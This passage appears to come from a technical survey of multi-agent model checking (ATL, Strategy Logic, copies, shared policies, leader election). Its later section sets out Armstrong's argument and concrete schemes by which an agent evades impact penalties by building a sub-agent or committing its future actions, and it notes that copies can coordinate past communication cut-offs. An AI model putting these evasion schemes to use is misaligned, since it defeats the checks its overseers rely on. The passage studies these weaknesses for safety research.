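For a move to the left, agents 1 and 2 swap roles. The only way to avoid an error everywhere is to reproduce each step of the machine's computation correctly. If the machine halts, no correct instruction is left to name, so an error follows.

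Computable strategies are enough for this, since the agents can find the right actions by simulating the machine. The difficulty comes from how their views overlap, because each agent sees a difference that the other misses. A supervisor that pooled both views could tell a cell from the separators on either side, so it would no longer have to give the same order in both places.

There is therefore no general algorithm even for two sub-agents facing one outsider. Many individual cases, such as the door with the hidden bit, are still easy to settle. Verifiers can also restrict the problem to memoryless strategies, which depend only on what an agent sees now. Galimullin and colleagues explain in *I Would If I Could* that an algorithm can then guess a uniform strategy, delete the transitions the strategy never uses, and check whether the goal holds on all remaining paths. This restricted problem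 is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a solver for NP problems.

MCMAS works with memoryless strategies, so its negative results can be misleading for an agent that remembers its conversation. Suppose the scout's lamp flashes for only one step, and the buttons start working two steps later. A helper that remembers the flash can still press the right button. But unless the modeller includes that memory in the state, a memoryless check would find that the group can't open the door.

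### Hierarchies of observation

*Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) proves that model checking is also decidable for agents with perfect recall, even for ATL\*, if the model has hierarchical observation. This means that the agents can be ordered so that each can tell apart any two states that a later agent can. The computation can be extremely long, since no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time.

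The scout and the helper form a hierarchy because the scout sees the bit and everything the helper sees. Agents 1 and 2 in the Turing-machine proof do not form one, because each sees something the other misses.

An orchestrator with several parallel workers usually fails the condition for the same reason. Suppose one worker reads a contract and another reads a set of invoices. Each can notice changes that the other cannot, so we cannot rank either above the other. An orchestrator that reads both the contract and the invoices could rank above both workers, but the system would still fail the condition, because a hierarchy also has to rank the workers against each other.

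Berthon and colleagues show that model checking remains decidable when the hierarchy of who knows more changes during a run, provided that at every moment, of any two workers, one knows at least as much as the other. Workers in a relay can meet this condition. Suppose the first worker reads the contract, passes on everything it has seen, and then stops while the next worker reads the invoices. The first worker knows more until the handover, and from then on the next worker knows at least as much.

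Some systems may lose their hierarchy for a while but always recover it. Parallel workers that meet repeatedly and share everything they have seen would be an example. An algorithm exists for this case too, provided that every agent can observe the facts in the goal and the goal contains no further claims about what coalitions can force.

Another solution is to make all actions public. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues prove that model checking is decidable if every agent sees every action, even if the agents start with different private information. One of their examples is a blackboard system, in which agents read from and write to a public database. A developer could set up parallel workers in a similar way by recording every action in a log they can all see.

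| What members base their actions on | Does an algorithm exist for every model? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| What each sees now | yes | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Everything they have seen, pooled | yes | nonelementary |
| Everything each has seen, with hierarchical views | yes | nonelementary |
| Everything each has seen, with all actions public | yes | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Everything each has seen, with no restriction | no | undecidable |

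"Nonelementary" means that no fixed tower of exponentials is enough. The complexities for hierarchical views and public actions refer to ATL\*.

### Modelling what the agents can tell each other

In the strict door example, leaving one channel out of the model can reverse the result of the check. If the scout has a lamp that the model omits, the check will report that the group cannot open the door when it can. This kind of error is dangerous when the outcome is harmful, because the group can force an outcome that the check has ruled out.

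An analyst can guard against it by running the check with pooled views. Whatever the members could tell each other, a supervisor would already know it, and could order the actions they would take after hearing it. If everyone knows the starting state, three combinations are possible:

| Can members force the goal using only their own views? | Can they force it with pooled views? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
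| no | no | No exchange of their observations would let them force it |
| no | yes | It depends on what they can tell each other, and when |
| yes | yes | They need no additional channel |

The scout and the helper belong in the middle row, where cutting off communication can be a safeguard. An algorithm can always carry out the pooled check, so an analyst can use it to rule out an outcome even when the check with separate views is undecidable.

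The pooled check may be too cautious, because real messages take time and carry limited information. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. There are two equally likely types. If each agent reports only how likely it thinks a match is, both always report 50% and neither learns anything, whereas exchanging the types would tell them whether the connectors match. A modeller who adds a channel therefore has to specify which messages it can carry.

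The order of messages matters too. In another of their tasks, one agent has a table of yes-or-no entries, and another knows which entry they need. Each possible message is a separate action in a concurrent game structure, so the first agent would need 2⁶⁴ actions to be able to send any table of 64 entries in one step. If the other agent asks for an entry first, it needs only 64 actions, one for each possible question, and the first agent needs two, one for each possible answer. The exchange then takes two steps.

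Chu and Shen tested this difference with two Qwen language models and a limit of 64 tokens (small units of text). Both models answered all 100 cases correctly when the agents asked first, but only 74 when the agent with the table had to send its entries without knowing the question. Writing the table more compactly removed this disadvantage for tables of up to 64 entries. With 1,024 entries, the larger model received the whole table but still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until the researchers gave it more room to reason. ATL would count the group as able to answer in all these cases, because a suitable strategy exists once the information has arrived.

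Private channels are particularly important in security. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks in which an insider secretly helps an outsider pass an identity check. In a "terrorist-fraud" attack, the help works once but leaves the outsider unable to pass alone later. A model without a private channel between the two could not represent this collusion, so the paper's models let agents reveal particular variables to each other. It proves that model checking is decidable for a class of these systems, in which every member of a designated group sees whatever an agent outside the group sends to any one member.

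A channel can be something that no developer built for communication. If the scout can move a chair that the helper can see, the chair is as good a channel as the lamp. AI agents have opened channels that their developers did not plan. To find such channels in a model, an analyst can list everything that one sub-agent can change and another can observe, including files, error messages and delays.

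## What do extra copies of the same agent add?

The result of a delegation check depends on which agents the model includes. In the example of the door with three buttons, the check wrongly cleared a delegator that could spawn two sub-agents because the model included only one dormant sub-agent. If a system can copy itself, no list of agents is long enough, since the system could always start another copy. Standard ATL cannot avoid this problem because its models contain a fixed, finite set of agents and its formulas name each agent individually.

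If the copies are interchangeable, however, their names don't matter. At the two-button door, it makes no difference which agent presses which button, as long as both are pressed. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) uses this idea to build a version of ATL whose formulas refer to numbers of agents instead of named agents.

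### Counting agents instead of naming them

In a homogeneous system, all agents have the same actions available in each state, and the next state depends only on how many agents take each action. In a dynamic system, the number of agents can change at every step. De Masellis and Goranko assume an unlimited supply of potential agents, of which finitely many are present at any time. Every agent can idle, and idle agents don't affect the next state, so an idle agent is equivalent to an absent one in the model.

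Each possible transition has a *guard*, a condition on the numbers of agents taking each action. Guards are formulas of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication of variables. If L agents press left and R agents press right, the original door needs two guards in the closed state:

- The door opens if L > 0 and R > 0.
- Otherwise, it stays closed.

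These guards cover any number of agents.

The formula ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩ψ is true if C controllable agents have a joint strategy that makes ψ true whatever N uncontrollable agents do. C and N are numbers of agents, whereas ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ in the earlier sections named agents 1 and 2. At the original door, ⟨⟨2, 0⟩⟩ next open is true and ⟨⟨1, 0⟩⟩ eventually open is false.

De Masellis and Goranko prove that only the numbers of controllable and uncontrollable agents matter. If one set of C agents can force a goal against N others, so can any other set of C agents. Adding controllable agents or removing uncontrollable ones never destroys the power to force a goal, because any agent can idle.

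### A door with jammers

Suppose agents can also jam a button. Each agent can press left, press right, jam left, jam right or idle. The door opens if presses outnumber jams on each button in the same step.

To force the door open in one step against m outsiders, a coalition needs exactly 2m + 2 agents:

- *This number is enough.* The coalition puts m + 1 agents on each button. The outsiders can jam a button at most m times, so presses outnumber jams on both.
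- *A smaller number is not enough.* With at most 2m + 1 agents, the coalition cannot put m + 1 on both buttons, so one button gets at most m presses. If all m outsiders jam that button, the door stays closed.

The coalition therefore needs eight agents against three jammers. Waiting doesn't reduce this number, because the outsiders can block a smaller coalition in the same way at every step.

If the coalition could see the jams before choosing, m + 2 agents would be enough. Suppose the outsiders jam left a times and right b times, with a + b = m. The coalition then needs a + 1 presses on the left and b + 1 on the right, which is m + 2 in total. Five agents could therefore open the door against three jammers if they moved second.

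We can also ask about unlimited numbers by putting quantifiers in front of ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩:

- *For every N there is a C such that ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩ next open.* This is true, because C can be 2N + 2.
- *There is a C such that for every N, ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩ next open.* This is false, because C jammers can always stop C pressers.

Extra copies add power only if the transition rule lets them outweigh the outsiders. To test this for a harmful outcome, an analyst would fix the number of outsiders and check whether any C is large enough to force it. If none is, the system cannot force the outcome by making more copies of itself. For example, if a single jam on either button kept the door closed, one outsider could stop any number of pressers.

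### Holding a fortress

De Masellis and Goranko's main example is a fortress with three entry points. Defenders and attackers divide themselves among the points and can rearrange their forces every day. Each point has a lower and an upper threshold. A point falls if it has fewer defenders than the lower threshold, or fewer than both the upper threshold and the number of attackers there. If all three points fall at once, the attackers capture the fortress permanently.

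The number of soldiers can change during a run. For example, this formula means that C defenders can hold the fortress for three days against a growing army:

⟨⟨C, 10⟩⟩ next ⟨⟨C, 20⟩⟩ next ⟨⟨C, 30⟩⟩ next ¬captured

Suppose the lower threshold is 1 and the upper threshold is 10 at every point. If five defenders split up as 2, 2 and 1, the attackers need at least 3, 3 and 2 soldiers at these points, or eight in total. Five defenders can therefore hold the fortress forever against seven attackers, but not against eight, because no other arrangement would require more than eight attackers.

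If ten defenders all stand at the same point, that point never falls, so they can hold the fortress against any number of attackers. A fixed number of agents is therefore enough here however many opponents there are, unlike in the example of the door with jammers.

### Checking the formulas

The model-checking algorithm resembles the one for ATL:

1. Rewrite the formula so that each quantifier over numbers of agents stands directly in front of the ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ it applies to.
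2. For each state, decide whether the controllable agents can force the next state into a target set T.
3. Update T and repeat step 2 until T stops changing, as in ATL.

The first step uses the fact that adding controllable agents never reduces what the system can force. So if each state in a finite model has some number of agents that is enough there, the largest of these numbers is enough in every state.

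In the second step, the algorithm doesn't try every joint action. It writes a formula of Presburger arithmetic and uses a standard procedure to decide whether that formula is true. For the door with jammers, the formula simplifies to:

∃a, b with a + b ≤ C such that ∀c, d with c + d ≤ N: a > c and b > d

Here a and b are the coalition's presses on the left and right, and c and d are the outsiders' jams. If we keep C and N as free variables and eliminate the quantifiers over the others, the formula reduces to C ≥ 2N + 2, which gives the required number of copies for any number of jammers.

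Deciding such formulas can take exponential time or worse. If the number of agents on one side is fixed, model checking is NP-complete, and it takes only polynomial time if the number of actions is fixed too.

### What counting saves

Counting is also useful when the number of agents is fixed. Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles*, assign each agent a role in each state. The model records only how many agents in each role take each action. If n agents share one role with a actions, they have aⁿ joint actions but only this many combinations of counts:

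(n + a − 1)! / (n! (a − 1)!)

The door with jammers has five actions, which gives these numbers for the closed state:

| Agents | Joint actions | Combinations of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 10,626 |

Pedersen and colleagues prove that switching to counts doesn't change the truth of any ATL formula. Every joint action of a coalition gives some combination of counts, and the coalition can produce any possible combination by assigning actions to its members, so it can force the same outcomes in both models. If the numbers of roles and actions are fixed, the model grows only polynomially with the number of agents. It can still grow exponentially with the number of roles.

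Different roles can have different actions. In one example, several sensors watch for an intruder, and a supervisor can raise an alarm once at least k sensors have reported something. The sensors can force a state in which the supervisor is able to raise the alarm, but they can never raise it themselves. Adding more sensors would not change this, because none of them has the supervisor's action.

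### Systems that agents join and leave

*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) also studies systems whose agents can join and leave during a run. Each new agent gets a unique identity number, so a formula can cover every agent that ever joins. In one example, any number of trains share a tunnel, and the formula requires that whenever a train is in the tunnel, it knows that no other train is there.

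The specification language describes what agents know and what happens on every possible run, but it has no strategic operators. An analyst can use it to state that a harmful event never happens, however many copies join, but not that eight agents can force the event against three others.

The two frameworks also treat joint actions differently. In the open systems of Kouvaros and colleagues, the next state depends on which actions the agents take but not on how many agents take each one. This is enough to model the original door, which opens if "left" and "right" both occur, but not the door with jammers, which requires counting how many agents take an action. Kouvaros and colleagues note that their models could count copies of an action up to a fixed limit.

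They prove that model checking for open systems is undecidable in general, but they also identify a decidable class and provide a tool, MCMAS-OP. *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2020) later introduced methods and a tool for strategic claims about probabilistic systems in which the number of agents is a parameter.

### How real spawning differs

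Neither framework models how agents are created. The formula ⟨⟨8, 3⟩⟩ next open shows that eight agents are enough, but a delegator that starts alone must first create seven copies. This takes seven steps if only the delegator can spawn, at one copy per step, and three if every copy can also spawn one per step. Creating copies may also use up the delegator's budget or give outsiders time to intervene. A modeller can represent this process by adding a spawn action and dormant agents, as in the earlier sections, but must then cap the number of copies.

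A real copy may also inherit its parent's memory. In the models of Kouvaros and colleagues, every new agent starts in the same initial state, and in those of De Masellis and Goranko, agents have no private memory. In the example of the door with the hidden bit, if the scout were copied after seeing the bit, the copy would already know which button to press, while a fresh agent would have to find out some other way.

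Finally, sub-agents may have different tools. De Masellis and Goranko explain that their framework extends to several types of agent, each with its own actions and counts. But the modeller has to list these types in advance, so the model leaves out any tool the delegator builds later.

Negative results are more robust. If no number of agents can force a goal when all are available from the start, a delegator that must first create them cannot force it either, because a copy that does not yet exist has the same effect as an idle agent. Inherited memory adds nothing, since the agents in the model already see the whole state. A new tool could still overturn the result by adding an action the model lacks.

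### Copies that share a policy

So far, copies have shared only the set of actions available to them, and the coalition could choose a different strategy for each copy. Copies of a trained system also share a policy, which is the behaviour they learned in training. If the policy is deterministic and the copies always receive the same observations, they always act alike.

Suppose two such copies stand at the original two-button door. They start with the same memory and see the same closed door, so they take the same action. Whether both press left, both press right or both idle, the door stays closed. They then see the same result and update their memories in the same way, so they are still identical at the next step. By induction, the door never opens, even though it is true in ATL that two agents with these actions can force it open.

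Adding copies does not help if they all choose the same action. With ten agents and five actions, the door with jammers allows 1,001 combinations of counts, but ten identical copies can produce only five of them, one for each action. Eight copies were enough to beat three jammers if they split up evenly, but even 800 copies cannot open the door if they all press the same button, even if nobody jams.

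Sharing a policy does less harm when the copies don't need to divide up the work. Ten defenders with the same policy can still hold the fortress forever, because the winning plan sends all of them to the same point. Five defenders with the same policy can no longer split up, so they can hold the fortress against only five attackers, down from seven when they didn't share a policy.

An extra copy can even destroy an ability. In the earlier example of a service that crashes without a reply, one agent was enough to prevent the crash, but two simultaneous replies cancelled each other out. If we add a copy with the same policy and the same observations, either both reply or neither does, so the service crashes either way. An extra agent is harmless in ATL because it can idle while the others act, but this copy idles only when the original does.

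### Giving two agents one strategy

ATL cannot express that two agents must use the same strategy, because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ lets each member of A have its own. Strategy Logic, which Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011) present in *Reasoning About Strategies*, can express it. The logic first chooses strategies and then assigns them to agents in a separate step, called binding. At the two-button door, we can compare these two formulas:

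- ∃x ∃y (1, x)(2, y) eventually open
- ∃x (1, x)(2, x) eventually open

The first formula means that there are strategies x and y such that the door eventually opens if agent 1 follows x and agent 2 follows y. Like the corresponding ATL formula, it is true. The second formula, which requires both agents to follow the same strategy x, is false. If there is an outsider, agent 3, we can add "∀z" after the other quantifiers and bind agent 3 to z. The coalition's strategy then has to work against every strategy of the outsider.

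*A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2012) points out that an earlier strategy logic could not express the strategy-stealing argument for board games such as Hex, because it did not allow players to share a strategy. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy as if playing second, since an extra piece never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

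Model checking is nonelementary for the full logic, but the formulas above belong to a simpler fragment with only one goal at a time. Mogavero and colleagues prove that model checking for this fragment is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL\*.

An analyst who has only an ATL model checker can get the same answer by changing the model. If all the copies see the whole state, the analyst can replace them with one agent whose choice determines what every copy does. At the door, this agent has three actions: both press left, both press right and both idle. None of these actions opens the door, so ATL gives the same answer as the formula with a shared strategy.

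### The same policy with different inputs

Sharing a strategy is more restrictive when agents see different things. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy as a function from states of the whole system to actions. If several agents share a strategy, it must be uniform for each of them. For example, if one copy sees a bit that another cannot, their shared strategy must prescribe the same action for both values of the bit, so the first copy cannot use what it sees. In effect, the strategy can depend only on common knowledge, meaning facts that all the agents know, all know that they all know, and so on.

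A trained policy turns each copy's own input into an action, so a copy that sees the bit can act on it, while the other follows the same policy with less information. Even two copies that know equally little may act differently if their inputs differ. A formula with a shared strategy therefore models copies with identical inputs well, but it may underestimate what copies with different inputs can do.

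The simplest useful difference between copies is a role label. Suppose one copy's instructions include the number 1 and the other's the number 2. Both can follow the policy "if your number is 1, press left; if it is 2, press right", which opens the door in the first step.

Labels restore all the power that ATL attributes to the coalition, because any joint strategy can be written as a single policy in which the copy with label i follows the i-th agent's strategy. Each copy must store the whole policy, although it uses only its own part, so the policy may not fit if the size of each copy's strategy is limited.

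### Breaking the symmetry by chance

Copies without labels can still act differently if their policy is random. Suppose each of two copies tosses its own fair coin at every step to decide which button to press. Their presses differ with probability 1/2 at each step, so the door opens within k steps with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is about 99.9% for k = 10.

As with the coin-tossing agent in the first section, this does not count as forcing in ATL. The method also works only if the coins are independent, because two copies that use the same random seed get the same results and always press the same button.

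At the door with jammers, extra copies can make up for a lack of coordination. Suppose there are three outsiders and each copy presses a button chosen by its own coin. The door is certain to open if both buttons get at least four presses, even if the outsiders see the presses before they jam. The probability of this in a single step depends on the number of copies:

| Copies | Without labels, using coins | With role labels |
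|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 12 | 85% | 100% |
| 16 | 98% | 100% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 100% |

Twenty copies without labels are therefore almost as reliable as eight with labels. If copies take few resources to run, preventing them from coordinating may be a weak safeguard.

### Choosing a leader

Computer scientists have long studied the same problem in networks of identical processors. In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that identical deterministic processors connected in a ring cannot choose a *leader*, a single processor that all the others recognise as having a special role. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* summarises the argument for a ring of four. Opposite processors can always remain in the same state, so if one declares itself the leader, the other does too. The processors therefore end up with two leaders or never finish.

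The lecture notes *Leader Election* give an induction much like the one for the door. If all the processors in a ring start in the same state, they send and receive the same messages and do the same calculations, so they end every round in the same state, even if each is given the total number of processors. Communication does not help, because each processor could have computed the contents of the messages it receives from its own state.

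Itai and Rodeh show how random choices solve the problem when the processors know the size of the ring. Their simplest algorithm works in phases:

1. At first, all the processors are active. If a of them are active, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/a.
2. Each candidate sends a signal around the ring, so that every processor can count the candidates.
3. If there is exactly one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase. If there are none, all the active processors try again.

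The algorithm could run forever, but the average number of phases is always below 2.72 and approaches 2.44 as the ring grows. Copies of an AI agent could use the same method if they can exchange messages and know how many copies there are. The leader can then give each copy a label, so the copies need randomness only once. In the example of the door with jammers, eight copies can force the door open once they have labels, provided that the outsiders did not interfere with their messages.

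Often the copies do not need an election, because something already distinguishes them. If each processor has a unique number, the one with the highest number can become the leader. In a star-shaped network, the processor in the centre can take the role because it has more connections than the others. Similarly, a delegator that starts several sub-agents can give each one different instructions. Even exact copying can leave a useful difference. When a program on a Unix computer copies itself with "fork", the original receives the new copy's identification number and the copy receives a zero. The two programs are otherwise almost identical, but they can use this number to press different buttons.

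## Why can a measure of one agent's power miss a sub-agent it builds?

The checks so far start from a named outcome and test who can force it. Some AI safety researchers have instead tried to limit an agent's power in general. They measure how much the agent could achieve and penalize actions that change this amount. In the 2020 post *Appendix*, Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent can avoid the penalty by building a second agent. The measure covers only what the builder could achieve, so it can stay constant while the second agent becomes very powerful.

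### A penalty for changes in power

Armstrong's main example is attainable utility preservation, a method that *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed for agents that act to earn reward. Designers may specify the reward badly, and an agent that pursues it may do damage before they can correct it. The method is therefore meant to keep the agent about as able to pursue other goals as it would be if it did nothing.

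The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(q, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state q and then pursued that reward function as well as possible. Rewards count for less the later they come. The penalty for an action is:

penalty(q, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(q, a) − Qᵢ(q, idle)|

The agent maximises its own reward minus this penalty, scaled. The penalty applies to increases in ability as well as decreases, because an agent that hides to avoid being switched off becomes more able to pursue its goals than it would have been. In the small simulated worlds that Turner and colleagues tested, five random reward functions were enough to discourage side effects that nobody had listed.

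### The robot that stays away from the teleporter

In Armstrong's example, a robot stands in a very long corridor and earns its reward when a robot reaches a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain squares that let any robot that steps on them teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

The only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that robots can reach only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from the nearest teleporter, so it could be on the red button in three steps. If the red button is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9, the robot's ability to pursue this goal is 0.9³ = 0.729. Moving one step closer to a teleporter would raise it to 0.81, and moving one step further away would lower it to about 0.656. Both changes bring a penalty, and if it is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor,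 always two moves from a teleporter, and never gains the power to teleport.

Suppose the robot can build another robot from parts nearby. While it works, it stays two moves from a teleporter, and walking there remains its fastest way to the red button, so its measured ability stays at 0.729. Once the new robot is running, the builder idles forever and is never penalized, because the formula then compares idling with idling. The new robot walks to a teleporter and teleports to the blue button, which earns the builder its reward. This plan is faster than walking if the walk takes at least three steps longer than building the robot.

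### The same example in ATL

Let d be the builder and s the robot it builds. Let "red" mean that some robot is on the red button, and "blue" that some robot is on the blue button. Suppose s has a fixed program that takes it to the blue button as soon as it can teleport.

| Question | Before d builds s | Once s can teleport |
|---|---|---|
| Can d force "next, red", given s's program? | no | no |
| Can d and s together force "next, red"? | no | yes |
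| Can d force "next, blue", given s's program? | no | yes |

Attainable utility corresponds to the top row. It already treats s's program as part of the world, since it is computed from what would happen if d pursued the red button while s followed its program. But it measures only d's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, and d can write a program for s that leaves that ability unchanged. The gain appears if we count s as part of the coalition, or if we keep s's program fixed and measure d's ability to reach the blue button.

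An ordinary check of "eventually, some robot can teleport" would show no gain from delegation, because d could always have walked to a teleporter itself and only the penalty kept it away. We can represent the penalty's effect by deleting every move of d that brings a penalty. In the resulting model, d can never reach a teleporter alone, but d and s together can get s there, so delegation restores a power that the penalty was meant to remove.

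The comparison with ATL is loose because attainable utility is an expected value, which rises as success becomes more likely, while forcing an outcome requires success in every run.

Attainable utility also rests on an assumption about what the agent will do next. Qᵢ is the value the agent would get if it started pursuing the auxiliary goal, which it has no intention of doing. The builder can exploit this by giving s the following program:

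1. If d starts pursuing the red button in the next step, dismantle yourself.
2. Otherwise, do whatever is best for reaching the blue button.

The calculation for the red button assumes that d pursues the button. In that case s would dismantle itself and leave d where it was before, so starting s brings no penalty. But d actually idles, and after one step s is free to do anything.

This argument is a thought experiment about capable agents, and its most doubtful step is building the sub-agent. A half-built robot without a program might already make the builder more powerful, so the builder has to decide on the program first and then assemble the robot around it. Armstrong gives examples where this works but does not prove that it always does.

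### Gaining power and losing it

The builder can idle without penalty because the penalty compares each action with idling at the same moment. A designer could instead use a baseline in which the builder had never acted. Under that baseline, the sub-agent must keep the builder's measured ability near its original level for as long as the penalty applies.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, summarise Armstrong's conclusion that, under this comparison, a sub-agent can bypass a penalty on gaining ability but not one on losing it. Suppose there is only one pair of legs, and the builder gives them to the sub-agent. The builder can no longer walk to any button, which counts as a loss unless the sub-agent obeys the builder. But if it obeys, the builder can achieve through orders whatever the sub-agent can, so the sub-agent's abilities count as the builder's own.

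A penalty for changes in both directions is harder to evade, but Armstrong describes a way to do it. If the builder was originally eight steps from a button, the sub-agent can promise to go there when ordered and to take exactly eight steps. The builder's measured ability then stays the same, and the builder never gives the order.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) also predicts that penalties for lost flexibility will favour sub-agents that the builder can easily stop or redirect. It adds that in some competitive situations, an agent can win by building a sub-agent that nobody can stop.

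### Turner's reply

In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner agreed that the formal measure can stop tracking the agent's actual power, but saw this as a design flaw that might be fixable. Turner then proposed replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own reward R. An agent usually seeks power to get more R, so the penalty should apply when it becomes better able to do so.

This closes the gap between the red and the blue button. Let V(q) be the most R the builder could expect from state q, and let V′(q) be the most it could expect after subtracting penalties. Penalties are never negative, so subtracting them can't increase what any policy earns, and V(q) ≥ V′(q). A sub-agent that limits the builder's ability to get R therefore also limits what the builder can gain from having that sub-agent.

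Armstrong replied that the measure still depends on a comparison with idling, which leaves two loopholes. Once the sub-agent exists, the builder can idle and avoid all further penalties, as before. The builder can also avoid a penalty during construction. Suppose the sub-agent could be ready in five steps. The builder programs it to waste one step if it is ready on time, but to start work immediately if it is ready one step late. Its useful work then starts at the same moment whether or not the builder pauses once, so building and idling lead to the same expected R at every step and the penalty is zero.

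Armstrong concluded that an agent can evade the measure whenever it can restrict its own future actions, whether or not it builds a sub-agent. For example, a robot that disables its own ability to turn can walk straight past the red button without becoming any more able to step onto it. Cartesian frames represent this kind of commitment as an additive subagent. Turner largely agreed but hoped that a better design would remove the incentive to evade the measure.

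Victoria Krakovna, who works on similar measures, pointed out that using the agent's own reward also has a drawback. Suppose an AI earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would discourage the AI from reading biology textbooks, because they would make it better at designing viruses. But the penalty would not discourage it from letting a virus escape if the resulting pandemic did not affect its ability to design more.

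### What counts as a sub-agent?

Correcting the measure by adding the sub-agent's abilities to the builder's requires a way to recognise sub-agents. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong asks whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or pieces of code on a thousand computers that occasionally communicate. The builder can also use any precise definition to work out what to avoid. For example, if the definition covers things that react intelligently to events, the builder can design a sub-agent that doesn't react in the ways the definition lists.

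Even a boulder could do the job if the builder rolled it onto the blue button. When the boulder passed the red button, we could ask what it would have achieved by turning towards that button, but a boulder can't choose to turn, and neither can a robot with a fixed program. The program determines the robot's path just as momentum determines the boulder's, so it is hard to say why only the robot's unused options should count.

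One possible test is to measure how much information the suspected sub-agent processes. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong imagines an agent that sends a robot to fetch a paperclip from behind one of a hundred doors. The robot can open only one door, and someone announces the right one after the agent has gone to sleep. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that understands the announcement always succeeds, so the success rate indicates how much information the robot processes. But if a guard blocks the way, a robot with a bomb needs far less understanding to get past than one that has to negotiate. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea.

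A measure may be able to penalise building a sub-agent without detecting the sub-agent. In a comment thread on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong discusses a proposal to have one of the auxiliary goals reward the agent for reaching any state other than the starting one. Building a sub-agent would then change what happens if the builder does nothing, so the builder would be penalised. Armstrong objected that this requires knowing what a sub-agent is, and the person replying said it requires recognising only the starting state. But even if building a sub-agent is penalised, the penalty may be smaller than for any other useful plan, because the sub-agent can control later penalties so precisely. The person replying agreed that this comparison matters.

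More recent designs avoid having to detect new agents by assuming that the modeller knows which actions create them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent an explicit spawn action and includes all active sub-agents in the state. Every sub-agent inherits the builder's values and must accept shutdown as the builder does. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) penalises creating agents that do not accept correction or do not pass this property on to their own sub-agents. Its analysis assumes that the actions that create such agents are known. These methods suit systems that start sub-agents through a standard command, but they protect less against sub-agents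 that the builder assembles in another way.

### Counting every coalition

Another fix would be to measure what each coalition containing the builder can force and add up the results. This would work in the teleporter example, provided the model includes s as an agent. The coalition of d and s becomes able to force "next, red", so the total rises even though d's own ability stays the same.

However, the total would also rise when the builder helped a person. Suppose a person near the two-button door from the earlier sections cannot reach either button. The only goal is to open the door.

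| What d does | Coalitions containing d | Coalitions containing d that can open the door |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 0 |
| spawns a sub-agent | 4 | 2 |
| builds a ramp so the person can reach the buttons | 2 | 1 |

We compare shares of coalitions rather than counts because adding an irrelevant bystander doubles the number of coalitions without changing anyone's power. The share that can open the door rises from zero to one half in both cases, so the measure doesn't distinguish the ramp from the sub-agent. It would discourage an AI from teaching people or repairing their equipment. If the model represents tools as agents, picking up a useful tool would count too.

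The builder's score also misses the sub-agent if we subtract what each coalition could force without the builder. Once s can teleport, it can put a robot on the red button without the builder, d, so d adds nothing to the coalition. The builder of the ramp would still get a penalty, because the person needs the builder's help to open the door.

The number of coalitions is another difficulty, since a builder with twenty other agents belongs to 1,048,576 of them. By monotonicity, the largest coalition is the most powerful, but it contains every agent, so it can force anything that can happen at all. A single total can also hide a dangerous gain if several harmless losses offset it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines four ways of comparing the power that different situations give an agent and finds that all of them leave many pairs of situations unranked.

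It is more practical to count only the AI and the sub-agents it started, and to check specific harmful outcomes. This doesn't penalise the AI for helping people, but it requires a reliable record of which sub-agents the AI started. It would also miss a person the AI had bribed.

Other researchers measure the power of people instead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) assess how well each person could achieve a wide range of possible goals. If a sub-agent locks people out of a building, their measured power falls no matter who built the sub-agent, so nobody has to identify it as the AI's sub-agent. But the AI has to predict the sub-agent's behaviour correctly, and the measure puts no direct limit on the AI's own power. A robot that learned to teleport would get the same score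 as one that stayed in the corridor, as long as people could achieve their goals equally well in both cases.

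## What if nobody knows the sub-agents' strategies in advance?

If a delegator and its sub-agents can force an outcome in ATL, they have a joint strategy that guarantees it, but the sub-agents might not use it. At the two-button door, some joint strategies open the door, but two trained agents will only do what they learned to do, and each may wait forever for the other to press first.

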